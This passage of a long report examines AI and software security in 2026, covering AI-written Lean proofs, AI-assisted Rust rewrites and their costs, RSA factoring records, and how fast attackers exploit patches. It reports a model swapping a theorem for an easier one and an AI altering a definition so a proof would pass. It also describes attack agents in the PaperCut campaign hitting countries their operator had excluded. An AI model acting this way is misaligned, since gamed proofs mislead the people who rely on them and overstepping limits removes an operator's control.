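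The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases, a number would have gone outside its expected range and given a wrong result, which the existing tests would not have caught. Apple's engineers also found an error in someone else's proof and repaired it for the values their own code uses.

The proofs assume that the compiler works correctly. One tool could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple tested that part conventionally. It also relied on tests and simulations to check that the code does not leak secrets. Apple says that such work takes "a tremendous investment of time and deep expertise", which few other software makers could manage before AI.

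### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI-written proofs are easier to trust than AI-written patches because a proof checker can verify them automatically. In the DARPA study, more than a third of Claude Code's apparently successful patches were wrong, and experts had to read them all to find out which. A model can fail at a proof many times without harm, as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs.

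The weak point in an AI-written proof is the theorem statement. Buterin lets models work unsupervised for hours and checks only the final theorems. He reports that one of them, a small open-weight model called Leanstral, once replaced the theorem it was supposed to prove with an easier one. Axiom, which uses AI agents to verify hash functions, guards against this with a tool that checks that the theorem hasn't changed. People still have to review the specification and the translation of the code into Lean, because no checker can tell whether these match what the programmers meant.

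Yoichi Hirai, a verification engineer who has long worked on Ethereum, said in an April 2026 talk, *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026), that verification is "cheaper than ever". In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes producing 200 to 600 changes a day, often approving them on his phone after the automatic checks pass. The number of changes is a better measure of activity than of finished, useful software.

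An AI-assisted project called evm-asm, which its developers call experimental, uses the same approach. They are trying to build a fully verified version of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the program that executes Ethereum's contracts, directly in assembly language. People mostly gave up writing assembly because it is hard to read and easy to get wrong. A proof removes much of that objection. For example, adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 instructions in evm-asm, because the processor handles 64 bits at a time and must carry between pieces. A reader who trusts the proof only needs to understand the specification, which is ordinary addition that wraps around at 2^256.

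The specification for the whole machine is a second version of the EVM, written in Lean to be easy to read. Buterin accepts that ten versions could all be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal mistake, but he thinks this is much less likely than a mistake in one of today's versions.

Large companies are using the method on code closer to release. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new encryption code in Rust and uses AI agents to help prove it correct in Lean. Rust's ownership rules make the code easier to translate into mathematics. The first verified parts are ML-KEM and the SHA-3 hashing standard.

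Proofs have also become shorter where engineers can reuse earlier work. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) report 300 to 400 lines of proof for a central ML-KEM routine with 500 lines of code, compared with 27 lines of proof per line of code for the seL4 kernel. Engineers wrote the ML-KEM proofs by hand, so the improvement came from better tools and a simpler target. Arithmetic routines have fixed inputs and outputs, while a kernel must track memory that many programs share.

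### A small core and confined edges

Buterin argues in his essay that the present flood of AI-discovered flaws is a difficult transition to a world that favours defenders more than the old one did. He disagrees with some security writers, who believe that defenders will now always have to spend more on AI than attackers do. Once somebody has proved that a program can't break a certain rule, an attacker gains nothing by searching longer for a way to break it.

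He does not expect people to verify everything. He predicts that AI will produce a lot of careless code, which he thinks is often acceptable because a program with small bugs can be better than none. Software would then divide into a secure core and insecure edges. Edge programs would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. The core would control these programs, and engineers would keep it small and prove it correct. His candidates for the core are Ethereum, some hardware, systems for connected devices, and at least part of the operating system's kernel.

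Little Bird is a working example of this design, but ordinary computers are far from it. The Linux kernel has about 28 million lines of C, over 3,000 times as many as seL4, largely because it includes the drivers and file systems that a microkernel leaves out. Developers would have to move most of that code out of the kernel before they could verify what remained.

Buterin also values proofs for a more modest reason, comparing them with tests and with type systems, which reject operations such as adding a number to a name. All three make programmers state their intentions more than once, in different forms, so that a computer can check whether the statements agree. Any disagreement means that the program or one of the statements is wrong. But programmers may still make the same mistake every time, and the check will miss it because a computer can't compare any of the statements with what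 people actually want.

### When the proof describes something else

The most instructive failure of 2026 was in the digital currency Zcash. In its private Orchard pool, each payment carries a cryptographic certificate showing that the payment follows the rules, without revealing the amount. The rules are written as a circuit, a long list of equations that the payer's hidden numbers must satisfy.

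In late May the security engineer Taylor Hornby found that a circuit was missing an equation. He had searched with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the equation was missing from a routine that multiplies a point on a curve by a number. Without it, the routine did not have to use the point supplied by the rest of the circuit, so an attacker could substitute another. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby wrote an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a test network.

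Developers fixed the flaw within days, but it had been there since May 2022. They think it unlikely that anyone had exploited it, because expert reviewers had missed it for years. They cannot confirm this cryptographically because Orchard hides the amounts.

By then, a developer who uses the name oxarbitrage had already published machine-checked proofs about this system in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*. The proofs include a theorem that the multiplication routine gives the right answer. The theorem is true of the idealised routine it describes, but nothing connected that routine to the circuit Zcash was running, which lacked an equation and therefore behaved differently.

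After the fix, two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity spent a week reviewing Orchard and proved in Lean that the whole circuit accepts only valid payments. zkSecurity (2026) acknowledges that the consultants copied the circuit into Lean by hand with AI help, and that no tool confirmed the copy was faithful. A hashing component was also insecure when given an empty message, which made the required proof impossible, so the AI changed the definition of a message to exclude empty ones. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the change did no harm there. But a developer who relied on the proof when using the same component elsewhere could have missed a real flaw. The firm is now working on a version that a machine checks against the original circuit.

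Assumptions inside a theorem can hide mistakes in the same way. The developers of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces certificates showing that a program ran correctly, announced proofs covering 62 types of processor instruction. Gunton (2026) found in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that SP1 implemented one of these instructions, a jump, incorrectly. It left out a step in the official specification, which requires the processor to set the last bit of the address to zero before jumping. The theorem's assumption that every address was already a multiple of four excluded the cases where this step matters. An ordinary test suite exposed the error. Compilers almost never produce jumps that need this step, so the practical effect was probably small.

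A third danger is that users mistake a partly verified product for a fully verified one. Buterin describes a flaw from November 2025 in libcrux, an encryption library known for its proofs. The flaw caused the library to produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The proofs did not cover the faulty code, a fallback routine for certain Arm processors.

All three cases involve a gap between what people proved and what they ran. The documentation for the contract language Vyper calls this the "verification gap", and Vyper's *Deep Verification* recommends closing it one layer at a time, from the source code through the compiler to the machine that runs the result. Each added layer removes an assumption but requires its own specification and proof.

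### Attackers and discoveries that the proof leaves out

A proof about secrecy also depends on a description of what the attacker can do. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone who could read its messages could also split the key, a large number, into its prime factors. Since nobody knew a fast way to do that, the scheme looked safe. Ronald Rivest then pointed out that an attacker might trick the key's owner into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. By Rabin's argument, the decrypted messages would let the attacker factor the key.

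Side channels are a physical version of the same problem. An attacker a few metres away may be able to recover a key by recording small changes in a device's power use or electrical signals over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have proved some designs safe against an attacker who can measure a limited number of points in a circuit. But real circuits also leak information about how a value changes from one moment to the next, which these proofs can miss.

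Even a proof that models the attacker well may rest on an assumption that later weakens. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, is secure only while nobody can factor the large number in a public key. In September 2026 two teams using AI coding agents raised the factoring record from 829 bits, where it had stood since 2020, to 862 and then 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record with Claude, said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). His agents sped up known methods and did not invent a new one.

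In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, using less computation than before. Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. A proof that a program implements RSA correctly is still valid, but it no longer gives much assurance that the program is safe if it uses 1024-bit keys, so the program's owner has to replace them.

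At the end of November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was examining a rumoured claim that somebody had broken 2048-bit RSA, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Nobody had published evidence for it by 30 November. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) cites a cryptographer who said a forthcoming Anthropic paper was "very significant" but no threat to RSA.

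Newer cryptographic methods may be at greater risk because people have studied them for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No product in use depended on HAWK. The sensible precaution is to build software so that its owners can quickly switch to another algorithm, though switching also requires a new implementation and a new proof.

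### How much code has a stable specification?

When Hirai joined the Ethereum project in 2016, he wrote that a career in formal verification made sense only in rare cases, where the target follows "short, simple rules" and carries a lot of value (*Dev Update*, Reitwiessner, 2016). AI has made proofs cheaper, so the target no longer needs to carry as much value. It has done less to reduce the need for simple rules, since people still need to know what the program should do.

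| Software | A rule that people can state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The output matches the published standard | Physical leaks, and algorithms that weaken |
| Compression | Unpacking a packed file returns the original | Damaged or malicious files need further rules |
| File and network parsers | The program accepts exactly what the format allows | Real files often break the published format |
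| Small kernels | Each program reaches only its own memory | Proofs have to change with the code |
| Browsers and business software | A few narrow rules, such as never exposing a password | Nobody has written down everything it should do |

The projects on CISA's list of critical open-source software contain a corrected total of 102.5 million memory-unsafe lines, of which 4.2 million are in the 20 projects that mainly handle outside data. These 20 are the best candidates for a full proof because most of them implement a published format or protocol. But they also contain settings, logging and workarounds for other people's mistakes, which no standard describes. If between a quarter and three-quarters of their code has a stable specification, that is roughly 1.1 to 3.2 million lines, or 1 to 3 per cent of the list's total.

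The true share could be higher if engineers split large programs into parts with clear purposes, as Buterin wants for kernels. It will probably be lower for private business software, where the code is often the only complete record of what the program does. Nethermind sells formal verification, yet its *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* concludes that full verification does not pay for most software.

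A few per cent of the code can still matter a great deal, because many other programs rely on encryption, compression and parsing. But it is far too much to prove by hand. The middle estimate is that the world has 75 million lines of exposed, memory-unsafe open-source code. Proving half of that correct at seL4's pace would take between 60,000 and 125,000 person-years. For 1,000 specialists to finish in five years, AI would have to make them 12 to 25 times as fast. That speedup seems possible for writing proofs, but the specialists would also have to write and review the specifications, and AI models still make mistakes in those.

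Narrower proofs avoid much of this work. The rule "this program never writes outside its memory" applies to nearly any program, and it can be stated without describing the program's purpose. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a company that sells such proofs, reported one for Binder, the part of Android that passes messages between programs, which runs on three billion devices. The company proved that the Rust code that unpacks those messages never panics, whatever bytes an attacker sends.

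The company has also tried a method for old C code in the Linux kernel. It rewrote a parser for video cameras in safe Rust, fuzzed the two versions against each other, and proved in Lean that the Rust version has the safety properties whose absence from the C version caused a known vulnerability. It also found another flaw in the C code, an integer overflow, and helped fix it in Linux. Proving safety properties is a more realistic goal than proving full correctness for the neglected libraries in the Great Refactor, because it needs no complete specification and the old program shows how the new one should behave.

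## What would the rewriting cost, and who would pay?

AI models can now translate a program into Rust for well under a dollar a line. Reviewing the result, getting people to use it and maintaining it still take human labour, which costs more. The Great Refactor's budget of $98 million for 100 million lines would roughly cover the translation and one careful human reading, leaving little for adoption or maintenance. The project could still be worth the money, because one flaw in a popular library can cost its users several times the budget. But no single user gains enough to pay for the work alone, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have offered the full amount.

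### The price of a line

Porting Bun from Zig to Rust cost about $165,000 in model fees at list prices, or 31 cents for each of its 535,496 lines of Zig. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. By Sumner's count, the agents read almost 78 billion tokens, most of them repeated text billed at a discount, and wrote 690 million. If a line of Rust takes about ten tokens, the finished program makes up around 1 per cent of what they wrote. The rest was reasoning, reviews and code they later replaced. The price per line therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the code needs, and tangled C could need more than Bun did.

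Anthropic (2026) puts the old cost of migrating a million lines, including engineers' time, at $3 million to $4 million over four years. That is 10 to 13 times the bill for Bun's port, which covers only the models and not engineers' time.

Estimates for work by hand also vary enormously. Sumner thought rewriting Bun would have taken three engineers one year. Gergely's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates what the software company Sentry spent converting its code from JavaScript to TypeScript, a much easier change than C to Rust. Wallach (2026), who managed DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines of code in a keynote.

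| Work | Cost per line | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bun, by AI | $0.31 | Models only |
| The Great Refactor's budget | $0.98 | Staff, models, grants and overheads |
| Bun, by hand | About $1.70 | Three engineers for a year, at $300,000 each |
| Anthropic's figure for work by hand | $3 to $4 | Engineers |
| Sentry's conversion, by hand | $21 to $42 | About ten engineers over 18 months |
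| Industry estimate cited by Wallach | $1,000 | Not stated |

A seller of AI tools can claim almost any saving by choosing what to compare them with. OpenAI, for example, announced that its coding agent had replaced an old testing system at the software company Asana for about $12,000 instead of $6 million. Gergely asked how Asana had arrived at the larger number. Its staff had made a generous estimate of the time needed to convert one file by hand and multiplied it by more than 3,000 files, without allowing for people getting faster with practice. Airbnb had expected a similar job on 3,500 files to take a year and a half of one engineer's time, which would cost about $450,000.

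IFP's plan probably allows too little for models. It budgets $1 million a year for tokens over five years, or 5 cents a line. At Bun's price per line, the total would be $31 million instead of $5 million. Falling prices could close that gap, as could using cheaper models for the simpler steps, which Anthropic recommends.

### What the model bill leaves out

AI has also made testing cheaper, at least where the old program can supply the right answers. Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, with no ready-made tests for comparing the two versions. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks through both versions and compared the results. It then designed longer tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing whatever broke. Anthropic advises people to also run such tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they catch the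 faults. But realistic tasks aren't enough to test a library that reads hostile data, because attackers send inputs that no ordinary user would.

Human review has hardly become cheaper. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful reading, one review of 100 million lines takes 250,000 to 500,000 hours, or roughly 140 to 280 person-years. IFP's budget pays for 75 person-years of work by Rust engineers. The review would cost $39 million to $78 million at the budget's rate of $280,000 a year per engineer, including benefits and taxes, which is more than the translation would cost.

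Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers read code all day, never go back to check a correction, and read only as many lines as the original had. Bun's port added about a million lines, nearly twice as many as the Zig version had, although that count may include comments. Reviewers also have to read work they end up rejecting. In ten months, Microsoft's .NET team merged 535 of the 878 changes an AI agent proposed for one of its projects, though some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision.

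A port of part of the Ladybird web browser provides a separate basis for a similar estimate. Its developer directed AI tools through hundreds of small prompts and required the old and new code to produce identical output. According to the account quoted in Willison (2026), this produced 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, work that would have taken several months by hand. If that was full-time work, porting 100 million lines at the same pace would take around 180 person-years.

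Integration means fitting the new code into the programs that use the old code. For a C library, somebody has to preserve the functions that other programs call, package the Rust version for each operating system and help users switch. AI can write much of this code, but other projects still have to agree to accept it.

Owners also have to maintain two versions during a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer describes how a team used to expect to finish in nine months, but by then the old program had new features to port, and the work took 18 months or more. Bun's translation was so quick that this hardly mattered. But some users of a shared library will stay on the C version for years after the Rust version is ready, and somebody has to fix flaws in both.

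Maintaining the rewritten libraries is the least certain cost. The organisation IFP proposes would close after about five years, and its budget has no money for later upkeep. The Great Refactor's target amounts to roughly 480 libraries of the size on CISA's list. If one paid engineer could look after ten of them, maintaining them all would cost about $13 million a year. The cost could be much lower if AI agents do most of the work, but the large AI-made ports are too new for anyone to know.

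### GitHub's 800,000 lines

GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust shows how much one engineer can do when people read less of the code. The runtime manages the coding assistant's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The port produced 800,000 lines of production Rust, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). It took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub replaced the old runtime piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The tokens cost about $120,000, or 15 cents per line of Rust.

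GitHub's publicity credited the Rust port to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Stephen Toub led the port but that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimated that a whole team would have needed "a year or two" without agents (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

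At Toub's pace, getting through 100 million lines would take about 40 person-years of full-time work, not counting his teammates' hours. IFP's 15 Rust engineers could do that in three years. So the plan is affordable if its engineers check the code mostly by running tests, as GitHub's did, but not if they read all of it.

However, the original runtime was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so GitHub's port had few if any memory errors to remove, though it made the runtime three to six times faster in its standard configuration. The port was also easier than translating C, because TypeScript programmers never have to decide when to free memory.

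### Microsoft's million lines a month

Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, set the most ambitious target. In a job advertisement on 20 December 2025, he wrote that he wanted to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030, with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Four days later, after the post had attracted wide attention, he added that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. He said that his team was researching tools for moving code between languages, and that he had not meant to imply that Rust was the endpoint.

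Toub's port ran at about 240,000 lines a month. Bun's took 11 days to merge but about nine weeks to reach a public preview. Over those nine weeks it averaged 250,000 lines a month, and other people helped. Both rates are about a quarter of Hunt's target of a million. An engineer would have to read almost two lines a second to get through a million in a working month, so the target makes sense only if machines do nearly all the checking.

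In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months. He worries that the boards of banks and government agencies will put off work on their old systems while they wait for such tools. He tells them to start now on five things:

1. Separate the system into components that they can replace one at a time.
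2. Learn what the system is supposed to do, so that they can judge any difference between old and new.
3. Make the code more uniform, which makes it easier to translate.
4. Build automated tests, using the old system's behaviour as a guide.
5. Arrange to run old and new components in parallel and compare the results.

The ports of 2026 support him on balance. Bun and the Copilot runtime both had good tests and engineers who understood the code, so most of this preparation was already done. Krieger's port does suggest that AI can now take over much of the fourth step. The second step is harder to automate for a pension system whose rules exist only in the code and in the memories of retired staff.

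### Where the $2 billion saving comes from

IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each costs $3,000 to fix, and that 70 per cent are memory errors. Preventing one memory error would then save, on average,

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000.

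A total saving of $2 billion therefore implies about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities, or 83,000 without the saving on fixes. IFP does not give this number. It may have assumed one vulnerability of any kind per thousand lines, or 100,000 in all, and counted 70 per cent of them as memory vulnerabilities. That would make 70,000, and a saving of $1.9 billion.

That density is plausible for ordinary C but far too high for very careful work. At Google's historical rate for C and C++ in Android, about one memory vulnerability per thousand lines, 100 million lines would contain about 100,000. OpenBSD's rate was at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per thousand lines of new or altered code. If 70 per cent of those were memory errors, 100 million lines would contain only about 2,300.

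The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is just as uncertain. They have exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. That is close to IFP's 0.5 per cent, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The share could rise as AI makes exploits easier to write.

| Memory vulnerabilities in 100 million lines | 0.1% exploited | 0.5% exploited | 2% exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
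| 2,300 (OpenBSD's rate) | $18 million | $62 million | $230 million |
| 74,000 (implied by IFP) | $580 million | $2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 100,000 (Android's rate) | $780 million | $2.7 billion | $9.9 billion |

If IFP's figure for the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is right, the project would recover its $98 million by preventing about 3,600 memory vulnerabilities, or one for every 27,500 lines of code. Neglected libraries probably contain more than that. Firefox had been tested heavily for years, yet in April 2026 alone Mozilla fixed one flaw for every 26,000 lines of its C and C++ code, although not all of those flaws were memory errors.

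The $4.8 million figure may be much too low for the most important libraries, because a single flaw in one of them can cause thousands of break-ins. IFP cites an estimate that cleaning up after OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw cost at least $500 million. Preventing one flaw like that would save five times what the Great Refactor would cost.

However, the $2 billion estimate of savings may be too high, because it credits the rewrite with removing every memory error in the old code, including those that AI-assisted patching would have removed anyway. It also assumes that everyone adopts the new libraries and that attackers who can no longer exploit memory errors don't switch to other kinds of flaws. A saving of several hundred million dollars is easier to defend and would still be several times the cost of the rewrite.

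### Who gains and who would pay

A project can be worth far more than it costs and still go unfunded. Suppose 1,000 companies share a $2 billion saving equally. Each gains $2 million, so none would fund the $98 million project alone, and each does best if the others pay. IFP proposes that the US government contribute $50 million to $75 million and that technology companies contribute 30 to 40 per cent of the total, with early access to the new libraries as an incentive.

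Companies that sell products containing these libraries have a further reason to wait. A router manufacturer would pay to replace its old C code, but its customers bear most of the cost of a break-in. Buyers cannot easily tell which model has the safer code, so they are unlikely to pay more for it. After Heartbleed, the owners of at least half a million affected servers likewise bore much of the cost. Buterin proposes making owners of hacked equipment liable, which might lead buyers to demand safer products. IFP suggests that federal purchasing rules should favour memory-safe software, which would reward vendors directly.

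Maintainers have the least to gain. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for 20 years might receive a Rust version written by an AI model. The volunteer may not know Rust, but would then be responsible for the new version's bugs. IFP acknowledges the shortage of Rust expertise and budgets $2 million a year for stipends and help with integration. That would be about $4,200 a year for each library if it were spread over all 480, although IFP intends it for only some of them. Five staff would work on adoption, so each would have to persuade the maintainers of 96 libraries.

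A maintainer can also refuse the Rust version. The organisation could then publish it as a rival, but somebody would have to copy every later improvement from the C original, and Linux distributions would have to choose between the two. A close translation in Bun's style might be easier for a maintainer to accept because it keeps the familiar structure. IFP would rather improve the design during the translation, which could make the library easier to maintain but harder to compare with the old one.

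### What has been funded

The Great Refactor itself has received funding only for preparatory work. By January 2026 Herbie Bradley had grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a non-profit that would remove memory errors from open-source code and critical infrastructure. Neither the government nor industry seems to have committed the $100 million since then.

Other grants for memory safety are small. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave $100,000 for 2026 to the Internet Security Research Group, whose Prossimo project works to get memory-safe software into use. The grant would cover the tokens to translate about 320,000 lines of code at Bun's price per line, or four months of one engineer's work at the rate in IFP's budget.

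Daws (2026) reports in *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation* that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a doctoral project at the University of Bristol on automatically translating C into Rust. The project will last three years, and the public funder UK Research and Innovation is matching Canonical's money, according to Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026). A student who started in 2026 would finish only shortly before the Great Refactor's deadline.

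Some money goes to Rust itself, on which every translation depends. In August 2026 the Rust project chose six contributors to support for at least a year, using donations from Google, Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and others (Lorusso and Beránek, *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence*, 2026). They maintain the language and its tools, not the libraries that others might translate into it. The first round came to $350,000, according to the Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* (2026).

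Companies have paid most readily for code they run themselves, as Google did with giflib, GitHub with Copilot and Anthropic with Bun. Philanthropists could afford the rest. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, and the Great Refactor would cost 0.4 per cent of that.

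## Do fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws?

Fixes often arrive too late for the servers that companies and schools run themselves. Attackers can now turn some patches into working exploits within a day, while organisations take weeks to patch even half of the affected machines. Fixes reach browsers, phones and cloud services sooner because users don't have to wait for an administrator to install them. Patching late usually does no harm, since attackers are not known to have used the great majority of published flaws, but nobody can reliably predict which ones they will use.

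### From a published fix to a protected machine

Maintainers can take months to release a fix, and more delays follow. If the flaw is in a shared library, the people who assemble each Linux distribution have to package the new version, and every company that copied the library into a product has to update that product. In October 2026, for example, a flaw in code that unpacks Brotli-compressed data affected both Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and Microsoft's .NET, so a server that used both needed two updates. Microsoft released its .NET update as an emergency fix on 25 October, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

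In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa and colleagues used data from 8.4 million computers to measure the delay between two applications' fixes for the same flaw in shared code. Across 80 such flaws, the fixes typically came out 11 days apart, and 118 days apart in the worst case.

The company that uses the software then has to find every machine that runs it, test the update with the programs that depend on it, and schedule a time to take the service offline. Some updates also take effect only after a restart. When the developers of PHP, a language that runs on many web servers, fixed two serious flaws in October, administrators had to replace the PHP program and restart the web server. Until the restart, the old code stays in memory and attackers can still exploit it.

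An update can also fix only part of a problem. The same week, it emerged that anyone could work out eight secret keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates browsers and servers use to recognise genuine websites. Node.js removed two eMudhra certificates from its built-in trusted list. But Gascón points out that some servers also trust the operating system's list, which may still include the two certificates. He wrote a second patch that makes Node.js reject the eight keys whichever list a server uses.

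### How a patch helps attackers

A patch shows where the flaw was. For example, anyone who compared FreeBSD's code before and after its patch could see which buffer overflowed and what kind of packet would cause the overflow. Attackers without the source code can compare the compiled program before and after the update. This used to take an expert, but AI models now do much of it.

An attack on PaperCut, which schools and offices use to manage printing, shows how quickly attackers can exploit newly disclosed flaws. PaperCut published an advisory about two flaws on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed an attack that began four days later. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the vulnerable and fixed versions of the program. AI agents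 using a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, compared the versions, wrote exploits and tried them on servers in Africa. They also built a small practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server. Just under four hours after the attack began, the agents broke into their first real victim, in Australia.

The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports this account with files recovered from the campaign, including comparisons of patched and unpatched versions and a tool for attacking many targets at once.

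GreyNoise's timeline shows the agents asking for permission to continue, so a person was still involved. The agents also attacked organisations in several countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, including China and Brazil. They gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, though that number might have grown because the attacker had not followed up every break-in. One of their three methods for gaining that control relied on two flaws from 2021 that the victims had still not patched.

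Others took less than four days. Some attackers had exploited the PaperCut flaws before the advisory came out, and security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of it, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. A school that patched on the third day would have been protected from the mass campaign but not from the earlier attackers.

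In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a tool that does this work without a human. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The tool compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. As of two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully automatic attack of this kind on real targets.

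It is unclear how well exploit_agent works. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it held password-guessing scripts too, so the AI-written exploits may not have obtained all of the data. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that a comment in the tool's settings labelled it a "pilot". Google adds that current attack tools are noisy and therefore easier to detect. Even so, a tool that checks every release weakens the old precaution of fixing a flaw quietly and hoping that nobody notices.

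### How fast attackers move

Google tracks the flaws it knows attackers have exploited. The table uses monthly averages from *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The last row is the difference between the first two.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited as zero-days | 8 | 11 |
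| Exploited only after disclosure | 2.5 | 7 |

Most of the growth came from flaws that defenders already knew about. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for new flaws. But Google counted 22 zero-days in August alone, which could be the start of a rise or just one bad month.

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation also fell, from weeks to days, in the second half of 2025. Attackers were using React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure. In February 2026, one group of attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had done so by the seventh day (Greig 2026, *Google*).

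These examples are all exploited flaws, so they do not show what happens to a typical flaw. Google knew of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. By late September the public catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries for the year, which makes the exploited share about 0.2 per cent. The real share is higher, because attackers keep some exploits secret. Google Cloud says its 2025 count of 90 zero-days covers only detected and disclosed ones.

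The number of exploited flaws also depends on how they are counted. VulnCheck includes any flaw for which it finds public evidence of exploitation, and it added 884 in 2025, compared with Google's 127. Attackers had exploited about 29 per cent of the 884 on or before the day the CVE appeared. Some of those flaws may already have had a fix, since some projects release the patch before publishing the CVE. Even 884 is under 2 per cent of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year.

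### How fast defenders patch

Verizon's annual breach report combines incident data from many organisations. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities were the starting point of 31 per cent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days over the same period. Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Their data predates the AI models released in 2026, so it offers little evidence of how much AI has contributed since.

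The 2024 edition tracked how quickly organisations fixed flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, which they have most reason to fix. After 30 days, 85 per cent of these flaws were still open. Organisations took 55 days to fix half of them, and 8 per cent were still open after a year.

Nappa and colleagues found a similar gap long before attackers had AI. They studied 1,593 flaws in ten popular desktop programs. For the median flaw, at most 14 per cent of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit appeared.

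### What faster patching would achieve

Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the fix every *h* days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then 2^(−t/h).

| Half of machines patch every | Exposed on day 1 | Day 4 | Day 14 | Day 30 | Time until 99% have patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 91% | 72% | 50% | About 200 days |
| 3 days | 79% | 40% | 4% | 0.1% | About 20 days |

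If attackers start on day four, as in the PaperCut campaign, patching ten times as fast cuts the number of exposed machines by more than half. If AI lets them start on day one, the same increase in speed cuts the number by only about a fifth. To have just 40 per cent of machines exposed by day one, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 18 hours.

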